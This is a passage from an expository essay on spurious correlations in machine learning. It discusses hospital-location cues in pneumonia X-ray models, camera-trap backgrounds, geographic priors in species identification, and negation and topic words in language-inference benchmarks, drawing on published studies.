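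van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove a result about calibration, which means that predicted risks match observed ones. They assume a single yes-or-no feature and a history of treating everybody or nobody. If a model is calibrated both before and after it starts to guide treatment, it cannot have changed any group's outcomes. Either each group's treatment stayed the same, or the change in treatment had no effect. The pneumonia example falls outside these assumptions because hospitals already treated asthma patients differently, but the reasoning carries over. The predicted 6% could have stayed correct only if sending those patients home had made no difference.

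A model's accuracy can therefore fall because its predictions were useful. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of a model that predicts which patients will soon return to hospital. If staff help the patients it flags and fewer of them return, more of its predictions turn out wrong. A prediction can also come true because it led to harm, as when a prediction of death leads doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment and the patient then dies. Like Cooper and colleagues, van Amsterdam and colleagues favour a trial that gives the model to some randomly chosen caregivers and compares their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients.

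Doctors' decisions can also enter a model through its inputs. Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* that an order for an unplanned blood test may show that a doctor already suspects something. The order can be a legitimate input if it reaches the model in time, but if the hospital wants a warning before anyone is suspicious, the order won't exist yet.

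They cite an evaluation of an early version of the Epic Sepsis Model, which predicts sepsis in hospital patients. Its AUC was 0.62 for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. Excluding predictions made after the first evidence that staff were planning treatment reduced it to 0.47, slightly worse than chance. Such exclusions also change which patients and predictions the evaluation covers, so Yang and colleagues caution that the drop does not directly measure how much the model relied on doctors' judgement. An updated version did much better in a similar check, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92 before patients met the criteria, and 0.80 to 0.90 when evaluators also excluded predictions made after the first relevant test or antibiotic order.

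## Location as evidence in wildlife photographs and chest X-rays

Where a picture was taken can help predict what it shows. A photograph from a Kenyan savanna is more likely to contain a zebra than one from a Canadian forest, and a chest X-ray from a hospital ward is more likely to show pneumonia than one from an outpatient clinic. Location is spurious under the causal definition, because moving an animal does not change its species and sending a scan to another hospital does not change the patient's lungs. Some developers of wildlife models still supply the location as an input, while others crop out the background.

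### Wildlife cameras absent from training

Biologists monitor wild animals with camera traps, which stay in one place and take pictures when they detect heat or movement. Each camera's background barely changes, so a model can learn to associate a particular rock or bush with the species that most often pass it. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, measured how much accuracy a model loses at new cameras. (The cow example goes back to this paper, which contrasts cows on alpine pasture with cows on a beach.)

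They used 57,868 pictures of 15 classes of animal, such as coyotes and birds, from 20 cameras in the American Southwest. They trained a neural network on pictures from ten cameras, then tested it on pictures those cameras took on other days and on pictures from nine other cameras. All the cameras were in one region, so the species and vegetation were similar at every camera.

| Input | Error at cameras used in training | Error at new cameras |
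|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 19.06% | 41.04% |
| Picture cropped to the animal | 8.14% | 19.56% |

Cropping the pictures removes most of the background and reduces the gap in error rate between old and new cameras from 22 percentage points to 11. This suggests that the background is part of the problem, but the experiment doesn't isolate its effect, because the cameras also differ in angle and lighting. Even on cropped pictures, the error rate more than doubles at new cameras. Beery and colleagues doubt that the mix of species explains the increase, because the overall mix was similar in the two test sets.

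Extra pictures from the same ten cameras helped only a little. Accuracy at new cameras was 80.6% after training on a quarter of the cropped pictures, 83.0% with half and 83.4% with all of them. Models transferred better to new cameras when detecting animals than when identifying them. When a detection model used all the frames from one camera trigger, its score was less than one point lower at new cameras than at the training cameras.

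The invariance definition is awkward to apply to a fixed background. If a boulder is in view of only one camera, comparing cameras cannot show which species appear with it elsewhere. A coarser cue such as bare ground can fail the comparison, for example if it appears mostly with coyotes at one camera and bobcats at another. The boulder could still fail a comparison between seasons. Beery and colleagues alternated training and test days because vegetation and species changed over the year, and splitting the pictures at a single date therefore made the task harder.

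The target-distribution verdict at familiar cameras is also unclear. Cropping lowered the error there too, but it also enlarges the animal and gives the network its location, so the comparison doesn't isolate the background's effect.

Using a classifier in another region is harder still. Beery, Morris and Yang (2019), in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, report that accuracy sometimes falls catastrophically because the backgrounds are new and some species were absent from training. They propose running a general animal detector, then training a classifier on a small set of labelled pictures from the new region. Researchers still use the 2018 pictures to study this problem. *WildIng* (2026), for example, tests a model on them and on pictures from the Serengeti.

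### Adding location on purpose

Mac Aodha, Cole and Perona (2019), in *Presence-Only Geographical Priors for Fine-Grained Image Classification*, took the opposite approach. They trained one model to identify species from pictures and another to predict which species people report at a given place and time of year. They then multiplied the two models' probabilities:

P(species | picture, place) ∝ P(species | picture) × P(species | place).

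The second factor is a geographic prior. It helps most when species look alike but live in different places, such as the European toad and the spiny toad. Suppose the picture model gives the spiny toad a probability of 55% and the European toad 45%, but 95% of the toads at the pond where the picture was taken are European and 5% are spiny. Multiplying the two factors gives 0.0275 for the spiny toad and 0.4275 for the European toad, so the combined model gives the European toad a probability of 94%.

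The gains were large for plants and animals and negligible for everyday objects like iPods, which people photograph nearly everywhere.

| Test pictures | Accuracy from the picture alone | Accuracy with the prior |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist 2017 (5,089 species) | 63.27% | 69.60% |
| iNaturalist 2018 (8,142 species) | 60.20% | 72.68% |
| iNaturalist 2018, larger images | 66.18% | 77.49% |
| 100 everyday categories | 50.15% | 50.70% |

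Nearly all of the improvement came from location. On iNaturalist 2018, the prior without the date already gave 72.41%.

Later work shows the same pattern. *RANGE* (2025) starts with an image model that is 66.1% accurate on iNaturalist 2018 and reports that every location model it tests improves on this. *Learning Administrative Boundary-Aware Location Encoders via Reverse Geocoding* (2026) also finds that adding location beats using the image alone. *ChiroEcho* (2026) predicts a bat's genus from its call, then uses the recording location to choose a species within that genus. This allows it to identify species absent from its training data. For two such species, it was correct on 69.5% and 95.4% of recordings.

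The practice is also routine outside research. iNaturalist is a website where volunteers upload and identify photographs of wild species. In a 2023 evaluation, its top suggestion was correct 75% of the time from the picture alone, 83% when the suggestions were weighted by a simple grid of past sightings, and 87% with a trained location model. *New Computer Vision Model (v2.16) with over 1,000 new species!* reports an average accuracy of 90.7% for a later version. iNaturalist (2026) lists another update to both the picture model and the location model in January.

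These gains are good evidence that, under the target-distribution definition, location is not spurious for ordinary iNaturalist photographs, although nobody knows how accurate the best predictor without location would be.

### When the geographic prior misleads

Mac Aodha and colleagues assume that people will use the model in the same kinds of places where volunteers took the training pictures, mostly in North America, Europe and New Zealand. The location model is also least reliable for animals outside their known range. Suppose the picture model gives a 90% probability that an insect belongs to an invasive species, but the location model gives that species 1% and its only lookalike 99%. Combining the two gives the invasive species a probability of about 8%. Location could therefore be spurious under the target-distribution definition for a project that looks for new invasions, even though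 it helps with most other photographs.

iNaturalist found a way to use such conflicts. It ranked 2.1 million dragonfly observations by how unusual their locations were and sent the top 223 to an expert, who found that 197 were misidentified. The other 26 included a species that had spread into Colorado. A strange location was therefore strong evidence of a mistake, but some of the exceptions were valuable discoveries.

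By default, iNaturalist shows only the species it expects nearby, and this filter removes the right answer about 6% of the time. Suggestions can also improve on average but get worse in some places. In the forum thread *CV suggestions have gotten much, much worse at San Jacinto Mountain*, a user links worse suggestions on that Californian mountain to a change in how iNaturalist trains its location model.

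A separate location model is easier to correct than a background that a picture model has learned to rely on. Developers can update it when a species spreads, or give every species equal weight when they don't know where a picture comes from. But the two models can still count the same evidence twice. Multiplying their probabilities assumes that, once the species is known, the picture carries no further information about the place, and Mac Aodha and colleagues acknowledge that backgrounds can violate this assumption. Suppose a toad's body gives no clue to its species, but the background favours the European toad by nine to one because of where it lives. If the location model also favours it by nine to one for the same reason, the combined odds are 81 to 1, a probability of about 99%, when the correct probability is 90%.

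### Species and recorded names

The causal verdict on location depends on what the label is. In a comment on iNaturalist's announcement of the location model, one user doubted that anyone could reliably tell California's three *Pseudacris* tree frogs apart by appearance, but noted that nearly all the identifications on the site agree with a published range map.

If volunteers consult the map before naming a frog, location is a cause of the recorded name. Moving the frog to another part of California would change that name but not the species. Location would then be spurious if the label is the frog's species, but not if it is the name in the database. Part of the measured gain from location could also come from agreeing with volunteers who used the same cue, rather than from identifying more frogs correctly.

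### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied a similar problem with 158,323 chest X-rays from three US hospital systems. Of the scans from Mount Sinai Hospital, 34.2% were labeled as showing pneumonia, compared with 1.2% from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% from a network in Indiana. The researchers trained neural networks on scans from Mount Sinai, NIH or both, and kept the Indiana scans for testing.

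The table gives each network's AUC, or how often it ranks a patient with pneumonia above one without. The last row is for a rule that ignores the X-ray and ranks patients by their hospital's pneumonia rate.

| Trained on | Mount Sinai | NIH | Both pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| NIH | 0.695 | 0.750 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Both | 0.805 | 0.733 | 0.931 | 0.815 |
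| Hospital's pneumonia rate only | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.861 | – |

The network trained on both hospitals scores very well on the pooled test, but within each hospital it does about as well as the network trained only on that hospital. Its Indiana score is significantly lower than its pooled score, though higher than the other two networks' scores there. Only 39 Indiana scans had pneumonia, so all three Indiana scores are imprecise. The comparison shows that the pooled score was misleading, but it does not show that training on both hospitals made the network worse.

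### An example with two hospitals

An invented example shows where the extra points come from. Hospitals A and B each have 1,000 scans. Pneumonia appears in 300 scans at A and 20 at B, so the pooled data contain 320 ill patients and 1,680 healthy ones. That makes 320 × 1,680 = 537,600 pairs of one ill and one healthy patient.

Ranking everyone at A above everyone at B puts the ill patient first in 300 × 980 = 294,000 pairs and the healthy patient first in 20 × 700 = 14,000. In the remaining 229,600 pairs, both patients are from the same hospital and tie. Counting each tie as half gives

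AUC = (294,000 + 114,800) / 537,600 = 0.76.

Within either hospital every pair is a tie, so the AUC is 0.5.

In this example, a sign in the lungs also appears in 80% of ill patients and 30% of healthy ones at both hospitals. Ranking patients by this sign alone gives an AUC of 0.75. A model that also recognises the hospital first ranks patients with the sign at A, then those without it at A, then those with it at B, and finally those without it at B. The last row of the next table is for a third hospital that has both A's and B's types of scanner and uses each type equally often for ill and healthy patients.

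| Source of scans | Hospital cue alone | Lung sign alone | Both cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B pooled | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| A or B separately | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Third hospital with both kinds of scanner | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.63 |

If we measure performance by AUC, the hospital cue is spurious under the target-distribution definition only at the third hospital. It helps on the pooled data and makes no difference at A or B alone. But a doctor at A or B who sees the pooled score of 0.87 will overestimate how well the model can rank patients there. Applying the definition does not reveal this problem, because it comes from the choice of test data. More than half of the pairs in the pooled test consist of patients from different hospitals, while a doctor deciding which patient at A to examine first compares only patients at A.

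As with the medical test in two clinics, a patient with the same sign is more likely to be ill where the illness is common. A patient with the lung sign has a 53% chance of pneumonia at hospital A and a 5% chance at hospital B. But a doctor can allow for this difference without a model that recognises the hospital from the scan.

### Did the networks use the hospital?

To test whether the networks used the hospital to predict pneumonia, Zech and colleagues made five datasets, each with 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from NIH. The overall pneumonia rate was always 5%, but the rate at each hospital varied between datasets. The third column below gives the results of the example's calculation for these rates.

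| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Rate at NIH | AUC from hospital alone | Network's AUC on pooled data | Network's AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The pooled scores were higher when the hospital was more informative, whichever hospital had more pneumonia, which is strong evidence that the networks used the hospital as a cue. The Indiana scores were lower for all four unbalanced datasets than for the balanced one. This suggests that the cue also harmed performance elsewhere, but the margins of error for the unbalanced datasets overlap with that of the balanced dataset.

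A separate network trained to identify the hospital was correct for more than 99.9% of scans from Mount Sinai and NIH. Heatmaps of the image regions it relied on highlighted a metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left and right. Because the heatmaps came from this network, they show that the token was available as a cue but don't show that the pneumonia model used it. Bell and Wang nevertheless describe the token as something the pneumonia model learned to detect.

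A model could still have identified the hospital with the token covered. Zech and colleagues divided each image into 49 regions. In a sample of NIH scans, they found that an average of 36 of the 49 regions in each image were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% confidence. They suggest that differences in scanning, processing or image compression could make the source identifiable.

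Scans can also reveal location within a hospital. A network could perfectly distinguish Mount Sinai's inpatient scans from its emergency scans, and the pneumonia rate was 41.1% for inpatient scans and 32.8% for emergency scans. However, the department alone is nearly useless for predicting pneumonia. Ranking patients by it would give an AUC of only about 0.51, because the rates are similar and most of the scans are from inpatients.

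Some of the difference between hospitals came from the labels. The program that labelled Mount Sinai's scans counted a report as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than the other two datasets used. Running the same report through Mount Sinai's program could therefore change the label without any change in the patient's lungs. As with the tree frogs, the causal verdict depends on whether the label means the disease or the entry in the dataset. Mount Sinai also had sicker patients, since most of its scans came from portable machines used for people too unstable to travel to the radiology department.

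Later studies give more reason for caution about moving X-ray models between datasets, but a drop in performance doesn't by itself show that a model relied on the hospital. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, tested a COVID-19 model on two datasets from the same institution and found AUCs of 0.76 and 0.67. The institution's identity cannot explain this difference. The second dataset covered a longer period of the pandemic, and the patients or scanning practices may have changed.

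Training methods designed to find stable cues have not reliably solved the problem either. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2021) compared ordinary training with seven alternatives, including invariant risk minimization, on chest X-rays from four sites. None of the alternatives consistently outperformed ordinary training on X-rays from sites the model had not been trained on.

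### When removing a cue lowers accuracy

A developer might try to remove every trace of location from the data. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, show that removing a cue can increase error even when the cue adds no information. They analyse linear models with more features than training examples. One of their examples has a label y and a cue s that both depend on the same three features:

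y = 2z₁ + 2z₂ + 2z₃, s = z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃.

The only training example has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = z₃ = 0, so y = 2 and s = 1. Many models fit this example, and training selects the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. Without the cue, that model is 2z₁. With the cue, it is z₁ + s, which equals 2z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃. Using the cue therefore gives z₂ the correct weight, even though z₂ did not vary in training, but gives z₃ a weight with the wrong sign.

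Which model is better depends on the test data. Suppose z₂ and z₃ vary independently around zero, with variances a and b. The average squared error is 4a + 4b without the cue and 16b with it, so removing the cue helps only if a is less than 3b. (The condition printed in the paper for this example is different, but it does not follow from the paper's general formula.)

The target-distribution verdict is a poor guide to training, as it was with the stand-in for a hidden common cause. The best predictor without s is the true formula for y, so s is spurious whenever z₃ varies, even where the developer would do better by keeping s.

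Khani and Liang found a similar trade-off in photographs of celebrities. The label was whether the person wore lipstick, the cue was whether they wore earrings, and the training set had 1,000 labelled examples.

| Group | Share of photographs | Accuracy with the earrings cue | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |
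| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |
| All | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% |

Removing the cue raised accuracy for people who wore only earrings or only lipstick and lowered it for everyone else. Overall accuracy fell by one point because earrings and lipstick are both present or both absent in 68% of this dataset's photographs. If the proportions within the matching and non-matching groups stayed the same, removing the cue would improve overall accuracy in any dataset where fewer than about 60% of photographs matched.

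Zech and colleagues balanced their data by giving both hospitals a 5% pneumonia rate. Balancing removes the correlation between cue and label, but it doesn't guarantee that removing the cue will help. Khani and Liang prove that a linear model that uses a cue can do better or worse than one that doesn't, depending on the other features, even when the cue is independent of the label in both training and test data.

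Removing one cue can also make a model rely more on another. When Khani and Liang removed hair colour from a model that used both hair colour and earrings, its accuracy for people with only the earrings cue fell from 37.0% to 33.3%. Covering the metal token on an X-ray could similarly make a network rely more on other traces of the hospital.

They had more success with a method that uses unlabelled data. They used a model with the earrings cue to label 50,000 additional photographs, then trained a second model without the cue on those photographs and the original 1,000. The second model's overall accuracy was 83.2%, almost as high as with the cue, and its accuracy for people wearing only earrings was 58.7%.

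## Negation and topic words in language benchmarks

Negation is a harder case than hospital location because adding "not" to a sentence can reverse its meaning, whereas sending a scan to another hospital does not change the patient's lungs. Researchers often give negation as an example of a spurious cue, yet a reader who ignored it would misunderstand the text.

In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides how they are related. The label is "entailment" if the hypothesis must be true given the premise, "contradiction" if it must be false, and "neutral" if it could be either. The Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), from 2015, contains about 550,000 such pairs. Online workers were given a photo caption as the premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label. For a caption about a woman selling bamboo sticks, the contradiction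 was that she "is not taking money for any of her sticks".

### Guessing the label without the premise

A model that hasn't read the premise should not be able to tell whether the hypothesis contradicts it. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test pairs correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a similar dataset with more varied premises, the classifier scored 53.9% and 52.3% on two test sets, compared with about 35% for the most common label. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, reached 69.0% on SNLI with a neural network. Their method significantly outperformed the most common label on six of ten datasets.

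In the SNLI sentences that Poliak and colleagues examined, all 52 uses of "Nobody" and 26 of the 31 uses of "no" were in contradictions. A worker who needs a false sentence quickly can deny what the caption says. "Sleeping" also indicated contradiction, because it rules out almost any activity in a photograph, and so did "cat", probably because so many captions were about dogs. Gururangan and colleagues note that even the most predictive words are not very frequent, so negation accounts for only part of the 67%.

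They then tested three models that read both sentences. The best was correct for 93.4% of the pairs that the hypothesis-only classifier got right and 72.7% of the others. Gururangan and colleagues conclude that such models rely heavily on clues in the hypothesis. The gap is consistent with this, but some pairs in the first group may also be easier for a model that compares the two sentences properly. Removing the easy pairs doesn't remove every clue. If a developer deletes all the contradictions that contain "no", the word appears only with the other two labels and becomes a clue to those.

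### Newer datasets and models

The same kind of clue appears in newer data. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave three language models the instructions that SNLI's workers had received. Classifiers that read only the resulting hypotheses were 86% to 96% accurate, compared with 72% on a matching part of SNLI. In Mistral 7B's hypotheses, 94% of the uses of "not" were in contradictions. In GPT-4's contradictions, the most common giveaways were instead "swimming" and "pool", and the top ten did not include "no", "not" or "nobody". A classifier trained on the human workers' hypotheses was still 88% accurate on GPT-4's, so the two sets shared many clues.

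Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, trained a small network on SNLI that reached 61.6% accuracy from the hypothesis alone and 89.4% from both sentences. The paper argues that accuracy up to 61.6% probably comes from spurious correlations. This claim is too strong, since a model could get the same pairs right by using both sentences.

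The paper also tests a repair in which a language model rewrote premises so that the same hypothesis needed a different label. A phrase like "nobody is" then no longer predicted contradiction. The network originally labeled both the old and new versions of a pair correctly 63.5% of the time. Further training on a mixture of rewritten and ordinary pairs raised this to 81.0% and lowered accuracy on ordinary pairs by only one percentage point.

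In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested language models by adding clauses such as "and green is not red" to hypotheses from MultiNLI. Such a clause is true whatever the premise says, so the correct label should stay the same. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 54.3%. When GPT-4 was given worked examples with step-by-step reasoning, its accuracy fell from 83.0% to 67.3%.

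Negation may not explain the whole drop. Adding phrases like "red is red" five times, with no negation, reduced GPT-4's accuracy from 85.6% to 67.4%. One of the six negated clauses, "history never change", is not obviously true, so it could turn an entailed hypothesis into a neutral one. That would affect about one pair in 18, too few to explain a drop of 31 points. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so these results are weak evidence about current models.

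*How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) reports that negation had too little influence on the answers of models whose weights are public, whereas it had too much in the inference tests. These models often complete "An animal that cannot fly is a" with "bird". The word "cannot" typically made them favour the wrong answer less strongly, but not by enough. Disabling some of their attention modules, which pass information between words, largely corrected the mistake.

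### A cause whose frequency depends on the writer

Deleting a "not" often changes the correct label. In an example from *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022), the premise is that a differential compounds to a hefty sum over time, and the hypothesis is that it will not grow. The hypothesis contradicts the premise, but would follow from it without the "not". Negation is therefore a cause of the label, as income is a cause of receiving food assistance.

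However, this causal effect does not determine how often writers use negation for each label. Suppose one group of workers negates 15% of contradictions, 2% of entailed hypotheses and 3% of neutral ones. If the labels are equally common, 75% of the group's negated hypotheses are contradictions. A second group might write entailed hypotheses that correct common misconceptions, and so negate 15% of entailed hypotheses, 2% of contradictions and 3% of neutral hypotheses. Only 10% of its negated hypotheses would be contradictions, even though "not" means the same thing in both groups. Relative to these two groups, negation is spurious under the invariance definition but not under the causal one.

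The causal verdict depends on taking the label to be the actual relation between the two sentences. SNLI's workers received a label and then wrote a sentence to match it. If the label is instead the one the worker received, negation is an effect of the label, and later deleting "not" would not change the label. Eisenstein notes that the direction of causation in language tasks is often open to this kind of dispute, and treats the text as the cause.

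The verdict also depends on how narrowly the evaluator defines the cue. A cue defined as "the hypothesis contains a negation" covers both the "not" in "will not grow", which affects the label, and the "not" in "green is not red", which doesn't.

### Pizza, sushi and a negated verb

Eisenstein uses a small artificial grammar to compare a word that affects the label with one that only predicts it. Each sentence has a food, a verb and an adjective, as in "the pizza was delicious". The label is positive or negative sentiment, which depends only on the verb and adjective.

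The grammar first chooses the food and the sentiment together, with probabilities that depend on a number α between −1 and 1:

P(pizza, positive) = P(sushi, negative) = (1 + α)/4,

P(pizza, negative) = P(sushi, positive) = (1 − α)/4.

The chance that a sentence about pizza is positive is therefore (1 + α)/2. With α = 0.6 it is 80%, and with α = −0.6 it is 20%. In both cases, replacing "pizza" with "sushi" does not change the sentence's sentiment.

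Topic words in real reviews can behave like this too. *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* (Wang and Culotta, 2020) gives the example of "Spielberg", which correlates with favourable film reviews but does not itself express an opinion.

The grammar then chooses the verb and adjective. A positive sentence has a plain verb and a favourable adjective with probability β₊, and otherwise a negated verb and an unfavourable adjective. A negative sentence has a plain verb and an unfavourable adjective with probability β₋, and otherwise a negated verb and a favourable adjective. The table gives the share of each kind of sentence for two choices of β₊ and β₋, using one favourable and one unfavourable adjective.

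| Verb and adjective | Sentiment | Uneven mix (β₊ = 0.9, β₋ = 0.6) | Balanced mix (β₊ = β₋ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| was delicious | Positive | 45% | 25% |
| wasn't disappointing | Positive | 5% | 25% |
| was disappointing | Negative | 30% | 25% |
| wasn't delicious | Negative | 20% | 25% |

In the uneven mix, 25% of sentences have a negated verb and 20% are both negated and negative, so 80% of sentences with a negated verb are negative. In the balanced mix, only half are, so a negated verb is useless as a cue by itself. Yet in both mixes, swapping "was" and "wasn't" reverses the sentiment of every sentence.

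"Pizza" at α = 0.6 and the negated verb in the uneven mix are equally good predictors, but only the verb affects the label. Both are spurious under the invariance definition, "pizza" relative to two sources with different values of α and the negated verb relative to the two mixes in the table. "Delicious" is also spurious relative to those mixes, because it goes with positive sentiment 69% of the time in the uneven mix and 50% in the balanced one. The verb and adjective together are not, because the pair determines the sentiment in both mixes.

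### Are all single-word correlations spurious?

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, argue that in a language understanding task every correlation between a single word and the label is spurious. They define a competency problem as one in which no single word carries any information about the label. With two labels, this means that

P(y | xᵢ) = 1/2 for every word xᵢ.

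The word "amazing" appears mostly in favourable film reviews, but a competent reader knows that it can follow "not" or be sarcastic. Gardner and colleagues accept that the word is useful to a developer who only wants to sort reviews. But if the purpose is to test whether a model understands language, they think the dataset should not let it succeed by looking for "amazing".

They also model how a dataset acquires such correlations. Suppose that a writer draws examples from a balanced source, but rejects a fraction r of the negative ones that contain "amazing" and draws again. Among the examples with "amazing" that remain, the positive share is

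1/(2 − r).

If r is one half, the share is 67%, and collecting more examples in the same way will not bring it closer to 50%.

A larger dataset also makes weaker correlations detectable. Gardner and colleagues' test for SNLI corrects for checking 28,000 words, so it flags a word only if the share of its examples with one label exceeds one third by about five standard errors. A word that appears 100 times must have one label at least 57% of the time to be flagged, while a word that appears 10,000 times needs only 36%. The test flags even "for" and "to" as clues to the neutral label.

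Gardner and colleagues tested whether such words influence a model by feeding single words to one trained on SNLI. The model's average probability of contradiction was 12.5 percentage points higher for the 50 words most strongly associated with contradiction than for the 50 least associated. They acknowledge that such unnatural inputs may not show how the model treats words in context. The model also has nothing else to rely on when given a single word, so some influence is reasonable.

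Eisenstein objects that these correlations are a normal property of language. In his grammar, every word is uninformative by itself only if α is zero and β₊ and β₋ are both one half. A larger grammar would have more such conditions, so ordinary text would almost never meet them all, even if its writers were unbiased. Calling every correlation spurious also groups "pizza" with "amazing", although tastes in food vary more readily than the meaning of "amazing". Conversely, the verb in the balanced mix meets Gardner and colleagues' standard, although the sentiment depends on it.

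I think the objection shows that we shouldn't use the standard to decide which cues will make a model unreliable, but it is a weaker argument against balanced tests. A model can score 75% on the uneven mix by looking only at the adjective, whereas no single word does better than chance on the balanced mix, so a high score there shows that the model combines the verb and the adjective.

Neither view explains why researchers single out negation. A developer can make the verb uninformative by setting β₊ equal to β₋, or make the adjective uninformative by setting β₊ equal to 1 − β₋. The verb and the adjective both affect the sentiment, so the causal definition also treats them alike. Eisenstein tentatively suggests looking at many tasks at once and preferring each word to be directly informative about only a few labels.

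### Necessary but not sufficient

Joshi and colleagues use two probabilities to distinguish negation from topic words. The probability of necessity is the chance that replacing the cue would change the label, among examples that have both the cue and the label. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the cue would produce the label, among examples that have neither. Both probabilities are low for a director's name. In natural language inference, negation is often necessary for a contradiction but is not sufficient for one.

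They estimated necessity by having a language model replace the cue in 20 randomly chosen examples, then relabelling the edited examples themselves. The estimate was 0.8 for negation and 0 for punctuation. The 0.8 is rough because there were so few examples, but the difference is clear.

Sufficiency is lower because a neutral hypothesis stays neutral when it is denied. If adding a negation always denies the whole hypothesis, it turns only the entailed hypotheses into contradictions. When entailed and neutral hypotheses are equally common, the probability of sufficiency for contradiction is therefore 50%.

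Joshi and colleagues define a cue's spuriousness as one minus its probability of sufficiency, so negation in this example is 50% spurious. In Eisenstein's grammar, however, its probability of sufficiency is 100% and its spuriousness is zero. This is because every positive sentence with a plain verb has a favourable adjective, and negating the verb always makes the sentence negative. Yet "wasn't disappointing" is positive, so a model that treats every negated verb as a sign of negative sentiment will make mistakes. The formula doesn't capture these mistakes because it measures only the effect of adding negation to sentences whose sentiment is not already negative.

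The distinction between necessary and irrelevant cues still helps explain what happens when developers try to remove a cue. Joshi and colleagues trained a network on data in which the cue and label were uncorrelated, then repeatedly erased from its internal representation whatever a simple classifier could use to detect the cue. Erasing an artificial punctuation cue had little effect on accuracy, while erasing word overlap, the share of the hypothesis's words that also appear in the premise, caused a large drop. When they erased negation, accuracy stayed high for longer than it had with word overlap, but eventually fell suddenly.

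They also tried four training methods designed to reduce reliance on spurious cues. Afterwards, negation was at least as easy to detect inside the network as after ordinary training. The methods may still have worked, because a network that has correctly learned the meaning of "not good" must represent "not" in some form. Detecting negation inside a network is therefore not enough to show that the network uses it as a shortcut.

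One network correctly classified 93.6% of the MultiNLI pairs with high word overlap but no entailment, compared with 56.2% of similar pairs from HANS, a dataset built to expose reliance on overlap. HANS uses constructions that are rare in MultiNLI, such as certain passive sentences, so some of the difference may come from unfamiliar grammar rather than reliance on overlap.

### Relying too heavily on a genuine cause

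Joshi and colleagues treat reliance on a necessary cue as a fault when the model ignores the other words needed to predict the label. This can happen because the cue is too closely correlated with the label in training, or because the model has not learned how the cue combines with other words, as in a double negative. Eisenstein's grammar lets us measure this fault. The next table compares three rules when the food is uninformative (α = 0).

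| Rule | Error in the uneven mix | Error in the balanced mix |
|---|---|---|
| Combine the verb and adjective correctly | 0% | 0% |
| Treat every negated verb as negative, otherwise follow the adjective | 5% | 25% |
| Follow the adjective and ignore the verb | 25% | 50% |

The second rule relies too heavily on negation. A model could easily learn it from the uneven mix, where only one sentence in 20 is an exception.

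The causal definition correctly classifies negation as a cause, but this verdict is about the sentence, so it is the same for all three rules. Under the invariance definition, negation by itself is spurious relative to the two mixes, whichever rule the model uses. An evaluator can learn more by comparing the model's answers across the mixes. The second rule's "negative" answers are right 91% of the time in the uneven mix and 67% of the time in the balanced one, which reveals a fault. But the third rule's "negative" answers also become less reliable, falling from 86% to 50%, so the comparison doesn't show whether a model relies on negation too much or too little.

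The target-distribution definition does take the model's behaviour into account, but it compares the model with the best predictor that does not use the cue. In both mixes, that predictor does no better than the third rule. The second rule makes fewer errors, so negation is not spurious in either deployment. This verdict is good guidance for a developer considering deleting every negation, but it does not count the errors the model could avoid by using negation correctly. Comparing the model with the best predictor of any kind would count those errors, along with every error unrelated to negation.

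The causal approach can identify excessive reliance on a cue if the evaluator compares the cue's effect on the correct label with its effect on the model's answer. Bansal and Sharma (2023) make this comparison in *Controlling Learned Effects to Reduce Spurious Correlations in Text Classifiers*. In the uneven mix, 35% of sentences would be negative if every verb were plain and 65% if every verb were negated, so the true average effect is 30 percentage points. Under the second rule, negating every verb would raise the share of negative answers from 35% to 100%, an effect of 65 points, which is more than twice the true effect.

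Bansal and Sharma give the example of a rating such as "8/10" in the text of a film review. The rating can indicate the sentiment when the rest of the review is ambiguous, but it can mislead a model when the text is clearly unfavourable. Their method estimates the rating's true effect, then adds altered reviews to the training data with labels that reflect this effect. They report that, on film reviews and toxic comments, it had the highest overall accuracy among the methods they compared and relied less on the spurious correlation. The effect is hard to estimate when similar text rarely occurs both with and without the cue. For example, a word like "kill" hardly ever appears in a description of a happy event.

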